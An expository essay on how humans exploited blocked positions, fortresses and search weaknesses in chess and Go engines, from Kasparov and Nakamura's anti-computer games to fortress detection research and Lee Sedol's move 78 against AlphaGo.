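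The same month, Michael Adams, the world number seven, lost 5½–½ in London to Hydra, a 32-processor machine with special chess hardware. The match was not much of a test of closed positions. Chess Scotland (2005) wrote that Adams did not adopt any anti-computer style, and in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the chess writer Mig Greengard described his approach as "normal" chess without obvious special preparation. Kramnik had insisted on getting a copy of the program he would play months in advance, but Adams could not get a copy of Hydra because it ran on special hardware, and it had played few public games.

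The grandmaster John Nunn, who had expected Adams to score 1½, concluded that with enough computing power a machine could also play quiet, semi-closed positions very well. Greengard noticed that Adams often lost without an obvious blunder, from positions in which Hydra had matched him strategically. He thought a human now needed a large head start from positions that the computer evaluated poorly.

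There was still some evidence that Hydra had weaknesses. Arno Nickel had beaten an earlier version 2–0 at correspondence chess, as he described in the interview *Adams can beat Hydra*. But correspondence players may use engines themselves, so his wins do not show what an unaided human could do against it.

In Kramnik's second match against Deep Fritz, in Bonn in late 2006, he repeatedly sought quiet manoeuvring positions, and Fritz handled them extremely well, the Washington Times (2006) reported. Not all of this was special preparation, since he opened the first game with the Catalan, which had just served him well against a human opponent in his world championship match. He drew that game and overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, he also missed winning chances in games 1 and 5.

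Kramnik needed a win in the last game and chose the sharper Sicilian Defence. Fritz moved a bishop out and back to its starting square in three moves, and also returned a knight to its starting square. ChessBase (2006) reported that grandmasters in the commentary rooms laughed at these moves before gradually seeing the point. They had preferred Black's position, while the engine's score had favoured White throughout. On move 25 Fritz played a pawn break that won a pawn five moves later, and Kramnik resigned on move 47. Levy's do-nothing strategy had relied on programs weakening their positions when there was nothing to calculate, but Fritz used the quiet moves of this game to improve its position.

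### Nakamura's 271-move win over Rybka

By 2008 few people expected a human to win a match against a top engine, but blocked positions still caused engines trouble in blitz. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster and one of the strongest online blitz players, regularly played computers on the Internet Chess Club. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) relays a reader's account that Nakamura would sacrifice material to block the position and then draw despite being a piece or two down. The computer was rated 3,600 on the site and Nakamura 3,300. The usual formula gives him an expected score of about 15%, so a run of draws, which scores 50%, would be far better than expected.

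In one game, Nakamura played Black against Rybka, the top engine of the time, and won in 271 moves. Each side had three minutes, with no time added per move. Copeland reports in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that the game began with the Grob, a weak opening, and that Nakamura did not try to exploit it. He let Rybka advance its pawns and gain space until the whole board was blocked.

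He then gave up both rooks for minor pieces. Each of these trades conventionally loses about two points, so Rybka was now about four points ahead on material. But its rooks had no open lines, and it could not break through.

The 50-move rule eventually made the engine stop shuffling its pieces. A player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The version history in *Crafty* (Hyatt, 2016) shows how an engine can apply this rule. The program counts plies (moves by one side) since the last capture or pawn move, and scores the position as a draw when the count reaches 100. The rule has no effect until the search reaches that point. An engine looking 20 plies ahead would first detect the draw after 40 moves of shuffling. From then on, every line of waiting moves scores zero, whereas a pawn move resets the count and keeps the apparent four-point advantage.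 Minimax therefore selects the pawn move, even if it opens the position for the opponent.

Mackenzie had seen a milder version of this in 2004, in a game against Fritz 7 with its strength turned down. He had blundered away two exchanges, but by move 45 the position was completely blocked. Fritz made 49 aimless moves before advancing a pawn on move 94, and another 48 before advancing one on move 142. The pawn moves did Fritz no harm because Mackenzie had no attack, and the game ended in a draw on move 192.

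Rybka's only way to avoid a draw was a pawn break, which Copeland considers a serious error. It was also very short of time by then and missed a chance to set up a fortress. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens as a joke, and delivered checkmate.

The fast time control mattered most at the end. Three minutes for 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move. With more time Rybka might have found the fortress, and the game would probably have been a draw. More time would have helped less with the original misjudgement. Mackenzie gave a position from his own game to Fritz 9 at full strength, and after 15 minutes the program still scored White 2.6 pawns ahead, although White had no obvious way to open a line for the rooks.

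Playing fast hurts a human too, but less in this kind of game. Behind a secure wall, Nakamura could make safe waiting moves almost without thinking. One of Mackenzie's readers estimated that Nakamura spent about two minutes building the wall and one minute on the 50 moves behind it.

By the test used for other cases, this was an exploit, at least in blitz. The engine misjudged blocked positions, and Nakamura repeatedly brought them about. Copeland, who watched many of the games, remembers another grandmaster getting draws the same way, and says the engine repeated its mistakes because it could not learn from earlier games. These are spectators' recollections, not a full record of results, so they can't reliably show how often the method worked.

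### Opening books, pawn penalties and "Anti-GM" settings

Programmers knew about the problem well before Nakamura's win. The easiest solution was to avoid closed positions in the opening, so their opening books usually had the engine start with the king's pawn. A book couldn't always prevent closed positions, because the opponent chose half the moves. In 2003, for example, Kasparov locked the position with a pawn advance on move 6.

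Some programs also chose their openings according to the opponent. Hyatt records that against grandmasters, one early version of Crafty played each opening about as often as grandmasters did, while against most other people it varied its openings more. This made the engine harder to prepare for but did not improve its play in blocked positions.

A second answer was to change the evaluation function. A few versions later, Crafty began to penalise pairs of locked pawns much more heavily when they stood on its own side of the board. Hyatt's example has black pawns on c6, d5 and e6 against white pawns on c5 and e5. Crafty had rated Black's position favourably because no white pawn ahead of Black's d-pawn could stop it. But the other pawns hem in Black's pieces and make an attack hard to meet.

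Adjustments like this could conflict. The version of Crafty that changed its choice of openings also halved nearly all positional scores, because the program had been giving up material for advantages that soon disappeared. This made material count for relatively more, which was a disadvantage against an opponent trying to sacrifice rooks.

Rebel, a Dutch program by Ed Schröder, had an "Anti-GM" setting with four options: "none", "active", "strong" and "smart". Schröder BV's *Rebel Century Online Manual* (1999) explains that the setting makes the program assume its opponent is a grandmaster and play in a more human and riskier way. Rebel first used it in 1998 against Viswanathan Anand, one of the world's best players, and scored 5 out of 8. The company believed that the score would have been lower without the setting, but it reported no games with it switched off, and eight games are too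 few to separate the setting's effect from the program's general strength.

Programmers could also write code to recognise a blocked position directly, and some versions of Crafty included it. Hyatt removed the code because it slowed the search in every game but helped in only a few. Richard Vida found that similar code slowed his engine Critter and lowered its rating.

### What ended human wins in even games

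The timing suggests that the special fixes were not decisive. Opening books that favoured open positions, Crafty's pawn penalties and Rebel's setting all existed before 2003, but Kasparov won with a wall of pawns that year. Rybka lost to one in 2008, two years after Kramnik's defeat in Bonn. If fixing the weakness had ended human wins, the fix would have come before Kramnik's defeat.

In the four matches above, humans won 3 of the 12 games in 2002 and 2003 and none of the 12 in 2005 and 2006. The comparison is rough because the players, machines and preparation differed, and Adams played half of the later games. Kramnik's games are more useful because he came close to winning twice in 2006, so he could still get good positions. But to profit from them he had to avoid tactical errors for hours, and a single one could lose him the game.

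General gains in strength explain this better than any anti-human setting. An engine that is better at everything else gives its opponent fewer chances to lock the pawns, punishes more of the mistakes made while trying, and defends better when the position opens. Better evaluation probably helped too. Fritz's play in the last Bonn game was hard to explain by speed alone, and Kramnik had preferred Fritz's positional choices to those of the much faster Deep Blue. None of the programmers published a test that would separate these causes.

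Kramnik thought that in 2006 a human could still beat a top program, though with great difficulty, but that by about 2010 humans had no chance. Few matches tested this, since organisers had little reason to stage contests on equal terms that the human was almost certain to lose. After Adams's defeat, Levy proposed giving the human an extra pawn in future matches.

The weakness survived because it lost engines so few games. Hyatt said he had dropped his detection code because such positions hardly ever arose, so recognising them would not raise Crafty's rating. Another forum member objected that closed positions were common and that the evaluation should account for them. Both could be right, since most closed positions can still be opened and only a few are permanently blocked. In April 2025, The Spectator reported, Stockfish still failed to recognise a permanently blocked position in a game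 against another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

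## Fortresses: drawn chess positions that engines score as won, 1990s to 2026

A permanently blocked position is one kind of fortress. In others, the board is fairly open, but a few well-placed pieces keep the stronger side out or lock its king in. An evaluation function that relies mainly on material will score all of these positions as won.

### A queen that cannot win

Albillo (1998), in *Chess Tests*, tried the commercial programs of the 1990s on positions like this. One was an endgame puzzle that G. Zajodiakin composed in 1929. White can't stop a black pawn from becoming a queen, but five correct moves lead to this position:

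- White: king g4, bishop f7, pawns f3 and g6
- Black: king h8, queen c1, pawn g7

Black's king has no legal move because the white bishop guards g8, the white pawn on g6 guards h7, and Black's own pawn stands on g7. The bishop and the g6 pawn protect each other, and the queen can't give checkmate alone. Black would win if White ran out of other moves and had to move the bishop, but the queen can't force that either and can only keep giving check.

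By Shannon's values Black has 10 points (queen and pawn) and White has 5 (bishop and two pawns). The difference stays at five however far the engine looks ahead, because neither side wins material. The programs scored the puzzle between 4.8 and 7.3 pawns in Black's favour. Rebel Decade 1.2 gave 4.80 after 13 plies, and its successor gave 4.92 after 18. Virtual Chess searched for six and a half hours and gave 5.42. A program would have to search about 100 plies to find the draw through the 50-move rule. Even that would not help when the fortress came up at the last ply of a search, and Hyatt had the same worry about Crafty.

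Every program found White's first move, but only because it delayed the new queen a little. Playing on, Crafty 12.7 put the bishop on the wrong square at the next move, and by move 8 Black had a forced checkmate. An engine that misjudges a fortress can therefore lose half a point when attacking, by giving up a real win to reach a fortress, or when defending, by abandoning a draw that it scores as lost.

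In a second puzzle, the programs did not even find the first move. Crafty 12.9 searched it for almost 27 hours, and its score went from −5.33 at 6 plies to −5.29 at 28.

### Guid and Bratko's test for flat scores

Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, proposed using this lack of change to detect fortresses. They argued that an evaluation function should guide the engine towards a win as well as indicate that the position is won. In a won position, a deeper search should find further progress, such as another captured pawn, and the score should rise. In a fortress no progress is possible, so the score stops changing beyond some depth. Several moves should also get nearly the same score, since none of them makes progress.

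The method works as follows:

1. Search the position to every depth from 2 to 20 plies and record the scores of the best moves.
2. If the scores level off and several moves share almost the same one, suspect a fortress.
3. To look for a way through, calculate an exact score for every legal move at each depth, up to a moderate limit. A move whose score keeps rising deserves more time, even if it starts well below the others.

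The third step takes extra work because alpha-beta search normally establishes only that the other moves are no better than the best one. In one example, White wins by sacrificing two of his last three pawns. Rybka on its normal settings did not choose the sacrifice even at 30 plies. When it had to score every move exactly, the sacrifice ranked first at 17 plies, and its score had been rising since the shallowest searches. Scoring all the moves to 12 plies took less than ten seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

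In another position, the leading programs of the time missed a fortress and gave up a win. Playing White, they all captured the black queen with a knight, which left them with a queen against a bishop but let Black close the position for good. Rybka put White between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns ahead at every depth from 2 to 20. White could have won by leaving the black queen alone and bringing up the king and knight to win a pawn.

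In their main test, Guid and Bratko used Rybka and Houdini 1.5a to analyse twelve fortresses from *Dvoretsky's Endgame Manual*, a standard textbook. Both engines' scores levelled off in all twelve, though Houdini's oscillated slightly. Guid and Bratko did not run a matching set of won positions, so the test doesn't show how often the method would mistake a won position for a fortress.

False alarms are possible, and the paper describes one. Rybka 2.1c, the top-rated program of 2006, gave every won position with a king and rook against a lone king the same score, 4.92, whenever it searched four plies or more. With a 10-ply search, it failed to checkmate within 50 moves in 19 of 100 such games, but with a 2-ply search it won every game from randomly chosen starting positions. A flat score can therefore mean either that no progress is possible or that the engine can't identify the moves that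 make progress. Guid and Bratko called their method semi-automatic and recommended it mainly for correspondence chess, where a human has time to check its results.

### Fortress detection inside an engine

Programmers considered similar rules for use during play. In *Endgame fortress handling*, a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Tsvetkov suggested that an engine more than three pawns ahead in an endgame should treat the position as a draw if its score had not risen by more than half a pawn in ten moves. He expected this to gain no rating points and perhaps lose half a point. A Stockfish patch that gradually lowered the score when nothing was happening had already failed its test. Tsvetkov thought it failed because it also applied to middlegames, where a pawn break may still be possible after a long wait.

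Another member of the forum had given 45 engines one second on each of eight drawn endgames and awarded full marks for a score within half a pawn of zero. Fire 4 did best with 67% of the points. A December 2014 build of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the time, got 37%, and Rybka 2.3.2a got 10%. H. G. Muller, another programmer, objected to relying on search at all. He thought an evaluation function could recognise most of these positions immediately from simple signs, such as a trapped king or long chains of interlocked pawns.

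The best-known specialised engine is Crystal, which Joseph Ellis derived from Stockfish and first published in August 2019, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Crystal*. It detects fortresses and skips fewer moves that look bad at first. In *Funny fortress position*, another TalkChess discussion, Ellis explained that when a line of play makes no progress, Crystal searches it further and adjusts the evaluation. A related engine with his code analysed a fortress from a game Stockfish had played against itself, which Stockfish had scored at about +4 for White. The related engine's score fell from 3.17 at a depth of one ply to zero at 15 plies, which took 0.20 seconds. Louis Zulli raised the usual objection that this does not help when the fortress appears at the last ply of a middlegame search. Ellis replied that Crystal extends those lines too, but limits the extensions outside the main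 line to save time.

It is unclear how much this weakens an engine. In *Crystal Update* (2020), Ellis reported no apparent loss of strength and perhaps a small gain, but he was comparing Crystal with his previous release, not with Stockfish itself, and the new release also included the latest improvements to Stockfish. Vida had found that code for blocked positions lowered the rating of his engine Critter, so some loss of strength is likely.

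### Penrose's position

In March 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who has long argued that human understanding goes beyond computation, drew public attention to the problem with a chess position:

- White: king e2, pawns a2, b3, c4 and c6
- Black: king a6, queen a5, rooks a4 and b5, bishops e5, f4 and g3, pawns a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5

Black has 33 points of material and White has 4. But the black king, queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by moving the king from one light square to another. A white pawn can capture either rook, but that would open the pawn wall and lose the game.

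Datta wrote in *CHESS#1244*, a column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that every engine scored this position as winning for Black. He added that an engine playing White would still find the right moves and draw, even while scoring its position as lost. An engine can choose the right move despite scoring it wrongly if the alternatives score even worse. White needs only to avoid damaging his position here, whereas Albillo's programs had to find several precise moves.

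The position is also very unlike those an engine normally encounters. Black has three dark-squared bishops, which requires promoting at least two pawns to bishops.

### A team of AlphaZero players

Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a set of 53 test positions around Penrose's. The set includes a second position by Penrose, variations on both, blocked positions and fortresses that Guid and Bratko had used. They wanted to know whether a group of players with different styles would solve more puzzles than a single AlphaZero.

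They trained ten players within one neural network, which receives a label telling it which player to be. The first player learned only from game results. The other nine also received a reward for playing differently from their teammates:

r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ·(ψ − ψ′)

- φ describes where the pieces stand after a move.
- ψ is the average of φ over the player's own games.
- ψ′ is the same average for the most similar teammate.
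- d is the distance between ψ and ψ′.
- ℓ is the distance the researchers want.

If two players differ by less than the desired distance, each earns a reward for placing its pieces where the other usually doesn't. The reward falls to zero at that distance and becomes a penalty beyond it, so that no player's style becomes too unusual to play well. The players developed different habits in castling, pawn structure and openings.

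Each player searches the puzzle separately, and a rule then picks one player based on the search results. The table shows the percentage of each set solved this way and the percentage that at least one player solved. The AlphaZero players ran 100 million simulations per position, while Stockfish 15 and Crystal had 20 minutes per move.

| Puzzle set | Single AlphaZero | Team, one player picked | Team, any player | Stockfish 15 | Crystal |
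|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose (53) | 45.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.0 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

In the Penrose set, an engine had to score each position correctly as a win, draw or loss, within a margin. In the other sets, it had to find the right moves. The team's advantage was only about two positions in the Penrose set and two puzzles in the Challenge set. Its gain of about 23 positions in the Hard Talkchess set is better evidence.

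The team also searches ten times as much as one player. To check whether this alone explained the gain, Zahavy and colleagues let the best single player search the Lichess puzzles repeatedly with different random seeds. It solved fewer puzzles than a varied team with the same number of attempts. In games against the single AlphaZero, the best player was about 30 Elo points stronger, and choosing a player for each opening raised the advantage to 50, so the improvement on puzzles did not reduce playing strength.

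With two minutes per move, Crystal solved 54.5% of the Penrose set and Stockfish 15 solved 42.3%, but with 20 minutes the gap nearly disappeared.

Zahavy and colleagues also tested why AlphaZero found these positions hard by starting half of its self-play games from the puzzles, without giving it the solutions. Its solve rate rose from 3.6% to 96.2% in the Penrose set and from 11.8% to 76.5% in the Challenge set. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the low starting figures came from a short training run. An ordinary AlphaZero with longer training and the same amount of search solved about 41% of the Penrose set, which is still far below 96.2%.

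The network had learned particular kinds of fortress. When it trained on 36 positions picked at random from the set, it solved 15 of the other 17. When it was tested instead on the 17 positions made up of Penrose's original and its variations, after training only on the rest, it solved 2. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that these positions were not beyond computation, and that AlphaZero struggled with unfamiliar positions and with exploring enough moves.

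### Leela's errors in simple endgames and parity problems

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaZero, has similar trouble. Zahavy and colleagues describe tests that the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson published in 2021. He took a collection of fortresses and added or removed pieces. The best Leela network did not solve all the resulting positions, even after a million simulations. In many cases it had not explored the right move enough, and in others it played the right move but scored the position wrongly.

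Endgames with very few pieces allow a more exact test, because endgame tablebases list the result of every position under perfect play. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela's moves with these tables, counting a move as a mistake only if it worsened that result. With no search, a strong network made about 47,600 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. With 400 simulations per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000, and none in three-piece positions.

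Without search, the network tended to do worst in types of position that were rare in the tables. Extra search usually helped, but not immediately. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network overrated the third, and Leela kept choosing it until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) examines a different weakness, in positions that depend on parity (whether a number is odd or even). In Nim, players take turns removing counters from piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Parity is hard for a neural network to learn because one extra counter can reverse the result, and even if only one part of the board is hidden, the rest gives no clue about who is winning.

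Chess has a similar problem when any move would damage the position of the player to move. Zhou and Riis built an example in which whoever first has to move on one side of the board loses, so both players use up their spare pawn moves on the other side. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But the value network evaluated both moves correctly, so the search switched to the winning move after examining only a few positions.

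In a worse failure, from a real game against Stockfish 12, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves and still had not found it after examining more than a million positions. The policy network had given the first move of the mate a fairly high probability, 16.5%, so the search presumably neglected a later move in the line. Zhou and Riis note that an alpha-beta engine would normally find such a checkmate almost immediately.

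### Stockfish and Leela in 2025 and 2026

Stockfish 18 came out on 31 January 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026), after the April 2025 game in which Stockfish misjudged the blocked position against Leela. The new version makes more use of correction history, a technique that adjusts the evaluation during a search. If searching a position gives a different result from the evaluation function's first estimate, the engine changes its estimates for similar positions. This could help with the last-ply problem, since results from one part of the search can affect the evaluation of positions in another part that the engine has no time to search.

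The Stockfish developers say that this and other refinements let version 18 evaluate fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but they give no figures. Version 18 was also up to 46 Elo points stronger overall than version 17. For version 19, also released in 2026, the developers announced a further gain of up to 44 points and new evaluation features for pairs of pawns, but no further improvement with fortresses.

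A related mistake is to count a piece at full value when it can never move again. The engine Arasan made this mistake in an online blitz game, where it captured a rook, left one of its own rooks permanently trapped, and lost. Its author posted the position on TalkChess as *interesting test position*. In a February 2026 test, Stockfish and a recent version of Leela found the right move at once, Crystal 5 took three seconds, and Arasan itself needed 44 seconds. The much older Deep Fritz 12 preferred the losing capture. One position is little evidence, but it suggests that the top engines no longer make the simpler mistakes of this kind.

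There is less evidence about how Leela handles fortresses. Steingrimsson's 2021 tests seem to be the most recent systematic ones, and Leela's networks have changed a great deal since.

### Can an opponent force the position?

A player who is losing to an engine can try to save half a point by setting up a fortress. Against an engine rated 800 points higher, a player's expected score is about 1%, so one draw in ten games would be five times the expected result. The player can win from a fortress only if the engine damages its own position while trying to avoid the draw, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

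A fortress is hard to reach because the defender must survive long enough to build it, and the engine must choose the line that leads to it over any line that really wins. Fortresses do arise in normal play, as the Stockfish self-play game shows. One of Albillo's correspondents had reached a similar position against a computer online, and the computer kept refusing a draw. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Nakamura more recently drew with Mittens, a chess bot, using tactics like those he had used against Rybka. But these are single games, and nobody appears to have published a series in which a player repeatedly drew with a current top engine this way.

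Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery that help explain this. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the starting position, often by steering the game into positions it knows well. An "expert" plays the best move in every legal position. Chess engines are clearly not experts, but an opponent who wants to exploit this must first lead them into unfamiliar positions.

In Go, researchers succeeded in training a program to beat one particular engine. There is no known published attempt to do the same against a full-strength chess engine. The closest is by Timbers and colleagues, whose method learned to exploit an AlphaZero-style chess agent that they had trained for the experiment and that was much weaker than a top engine. Other researchers have looked for inconsistent scores. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations before and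 after a mirror reflection or a forced move in 400,000 positions. This can reveal misjudged positions even when nobody knows the correct score, but it does not show how to reach them in a game.

The first of three common explanations for why chess engines might be harder to exploit than Go engines is that alpha-beta search considers every move, so it should not overlook a refutation as MCTS can. This is only partly true, since Stockfish also skips moves that look bad. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, in which White has a forced checkmate 30 plies deep. Stockfish still scored Black 2.84 pawns ahead at a depth of 30 and found the checkmate only at a nominal depth of 37. The explanation also doesn't cover Leela, which uses MCTS like the Go engines.

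A stronger reason is that chess games can end in draws. A chess engine can misjudge a position by about a pawn and still draw, so an opponent who wants to win needs a much larger error. In Go, with a komi of 6.5, every game has a winner, and one miscounted group can decide it. But this doesn't protect a chess engine from an opponent who only wants a draw, which a fortress offers.

The third explanation is that chess has fewer rock-paper-scissors relations between players. Zahavy and colleagues tried several ways of matching their players, including some designed for games with such relations, and none did clearly better than ordinary self-play. They suggested this might be because stronger chess players beat weaker ones. Their result is weak evidence, because all their players were AlphaZero variants and none trained purely to beat a fixed opponent. Some researchers had also made the same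 argument about Go before Wang and colleagues exploited KataGo.

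## Go programs before AlphaGo, and Lee Sedol's move 78, 1998 to 2017

Early Go programs were so weak that people who had studied them could give them huge handicaps and still win. Between people, a handicap rarely exceeds nine stones. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, and a difference of one rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan.

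### Giving a program 29 stones

In August 1998, at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe, Martin Müller, a computer scientist and 6-dan amateur, gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and beat it by six points. Many Faces was one of the strongest programs in the world and won the Ing Cup, a leading computer Go tournament, a few months later. David Fotland, who wrote the program, had bet a small sum on the game and was confident of winning.

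*Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes how Müller beat the program. He scattered stones around the board to look for weaknesses, and at first the program defended well. Then a confused fight in one corner left a black group with only one eye, and the program used too many moves trying to rescue it and attacking white stones in the centre. Much later Müller cut off a second group, which seemed to have two safe eyes. The eyes depended on each other, and he killed that group too. He thought most of the program's moves were reasonable. Its main mistake was to fight a stronger opponent on even terms when slow, safe moves would have kept much of its lead.

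Other people also won with very large handicaps:

| Person | Program | Handicap | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Müller, amateur 6 dan | Many Faces of Go | 29 stones | Won by 6 points |
| Janice Kim, professional 1 dan | HandTalk | 25 stones | Won by a few points |
| Jean-loup Gailly, amateur 5 kyu | HandTalk | 20 stones | Won |
| Three trainee professionals, about amateur 6 dan | HandTalk | 13 stones | One won, two lost |

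Müller was far stronger than Many Faces, so his win alone does not prove that he had an exploit. Gailly's results are better evidence, because he was about ten ranks weaker than the trainees, yet he gave HandTalk seven more stones than they did and won. According to computer-go.info, a website that collects results between people and Go programs, he played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament version, but he won mainly because he had spent many games looking for the program's weaknesses. The site estimates that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more against it. Müller (2003), in *Computer Go Game Records*, also lists wins by Gailly at 12, 13 and 14 stones, the last by 117 points, so the method worked repeatedly.

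### Monte Carlo programs and John Tromp's bets

By 2008 all the leading programs used Monte Carlo methods, and people found them harder to exploit. Their moves depended partly on random playouts, so an opponent who had seen a program blunder in a position could not count on it repeating the blunder. Shannon had suggested randomness for this purpose in chess, and in Go it was a side effect of the search.

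In 1997 John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist who was then a 1-kyu player, thought programmers' forecasts of a 1-dan program were too optimistic. He bet Darren Cook, a software developer, $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. The match took place in London in December 2010, when Tromp was a European 2 dan, and Cook chose Many Faces of Go to play for him. A preview on computer-go.info pointed out that practice games would reveal the program's weaknesses to Tromp, while the program would learn nothing from them. Tromp won the bet by taking the first four of seven planned games.

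Tromp lost a rerun of the bet in January 2012, 3–1, to a different program, Zen. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) gives Zen's rank as 4 to 5 dan on the online server KGS, so its win is about what you would expect from the players' ranks. Even so, one player wrote in the online discussion *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* that Zen threw away a big lead in the first game by playing random moves in other parts of the board. The same player had expected a series of games to favour the human, who could learn the program's weaknesses, but thought Tromp might have been tired because he started each game at eight in the evening.

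Neither match is good evidence of an exploit. If Tromp and Many Faces had been equally strong, Tromp would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of winning 4–0, and he may well have been the stronger player.

### Why MCTS falls into traps

Randomness did not fix a more basic weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. Some moves do well against almost every reply but lose to one narrow line of play. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied the clearest cases, which they called traps, in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). A player falls into a level-3 trap, for example, by making a move that lets the opponent force a win within three plies. The opponent moves, and whatever the player replies, the opponent's next move wins.

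They used chess for their experiments because short forced wins are common in it. About 12% of the positions they took from grandmaster games after 47 plies contained a trap of level 5 or lower. They tested UCT, the best-known form of MCTS at the time, and let it examine as many positions as a minimax search would need to find the trap. Scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the correct score for every trap move was −1. The table shows UCT's scores in four positions.

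| Trap | Move UCT rated best | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT still ranked the trap move, which lost by force, below the best move in each case, but at levels 5 and 7 it rated the two almost equally, with a difference of 0.01 or less.

To test whether UCT had examined the trap moves too little, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search from the position after the losing move, so that every visit went there, and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. At level 3 the score quickly fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, though some runs found the level-7 win. UCT was searching far too deep. In the level-7 position, nearly 95% of its effort went to positions more than seven plies ahead, in long variations that would never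 have arisen if the opponent had played the winning line.

Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps were unlikely in Go, because the result depends on territory across the whole board and games do not end suddenly. They also described "soft traps", in which a bad move leads to a serious disadvantage instead of an immediate loss. Soft traps can occur in Go, since a player who misjudges one fight can lose a large group or area.

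### Game 4 in Seoul

AlphaGo combined MCTS with neural networks and was much stronger than Zen or Many Faces. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 could give the October version a handicap of three or four stones and still win more than half the time, though DeepMind warned that it based its ratings on games between its own programs.

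Lee lost the first three games. In his log of the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, quotes a commentator who thought Lee had arguably abandoned his true style in the first two games to look for a weakness in the program. Kasparov had made a similar choice in 1997.

In game 4, on 13 March, Lee played White. He took secure territory early, let AlphaGo build a large framework in the center, and planned to invade it late. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commented on the match, said that Lee had been trying this approach since game 2 without success (Garlock 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game.

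Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's stones. He played it at L11, diagonally next to the centre point of the board. AlphaGo made the mistake of answering on the centre point, K10. The stronger reply was probably L10, directly below Lee's stone.

Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but had not realised it until about move 87. He then explained that he was using words like "realisation" to mean only the output of the value network. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that this output was about 70% in AlphaGo's favour at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

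The two moves are eight plies apart. A chess engine can settle most tactical questions at that depth almost at once. But a Go board with about 280 empty points allows roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ sequences of eight moves, so AlphaGo had to rely on its networks to decide which to examine. It searched again before moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position closer to the loss, and apparently still overrated its chances.

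More time would probably not have saved AlphaGo at move 79. In the online discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, players including Solomon and Kirby had a chart of the time spent on each move. AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to answer the wedge and took longer only at move 87. One player argued that if the evaluation stayed high for another eight moves, the problem was too deep for a somewhat longer search to find. This fits the trap experiments, in which ten times the effort often made little difference.

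### The bad moves after move 87

Once the estimate had fallen, AlphaGo played several moves that looked pointless to people watching. Some of them made its position worse by using up threats it might have needed later.

This happened because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. A loss by one point and a loss by 50 both counted as −1, so it did not favour moves that kept the game close in the hope of a small mistake, as a human professional would. Suppose one move leads to a sure loss by three points for AlphaGo, playing Black, and another makes an obvious threat that fails if White gives the one correct reply. The search also tries some wrong replies to the threat, and Black wins in those lines, so the threat averages slightly better than the solid move, at least until nearly all the visits go to the correct reply. AlphaGo plays the threat, Lee answers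 it correctly, and Black has lost a useful resource.

Berliner's chess programs had thrown away pawns in a similar way to push a loss beyond the last ply they searched. They did so because their search could not detect the loss, whereas AlphaGo already estimated that it was behind. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo [Video]* quotes Hassabis tweeting "We are in trouble now" at this stage. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

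### Did move 78 work?

Professionals admired the move at once. Gu Li, one of China's best players, reportedly called it divine, and Redmond called it brilliant. But by the next day, after reviewing the game with DeepMind's team, Redmond was convinced that the move "didn't actually work" against correct play. According to a reply in the online discussion that apetresc (2016) started, two other professionals, Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee, could not find a way to make the move work against correct play during their live commentary.

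L10, the correct answer to the wedge, was hard to find even for professionals. An Younggil, who followed the game, said he had not seen it. Solomon reviewed the broadcasts of Gu Li and Ke Jie, AlphaGo's next major opponent, and found that neither had examined L10 when they discussed the wedge.

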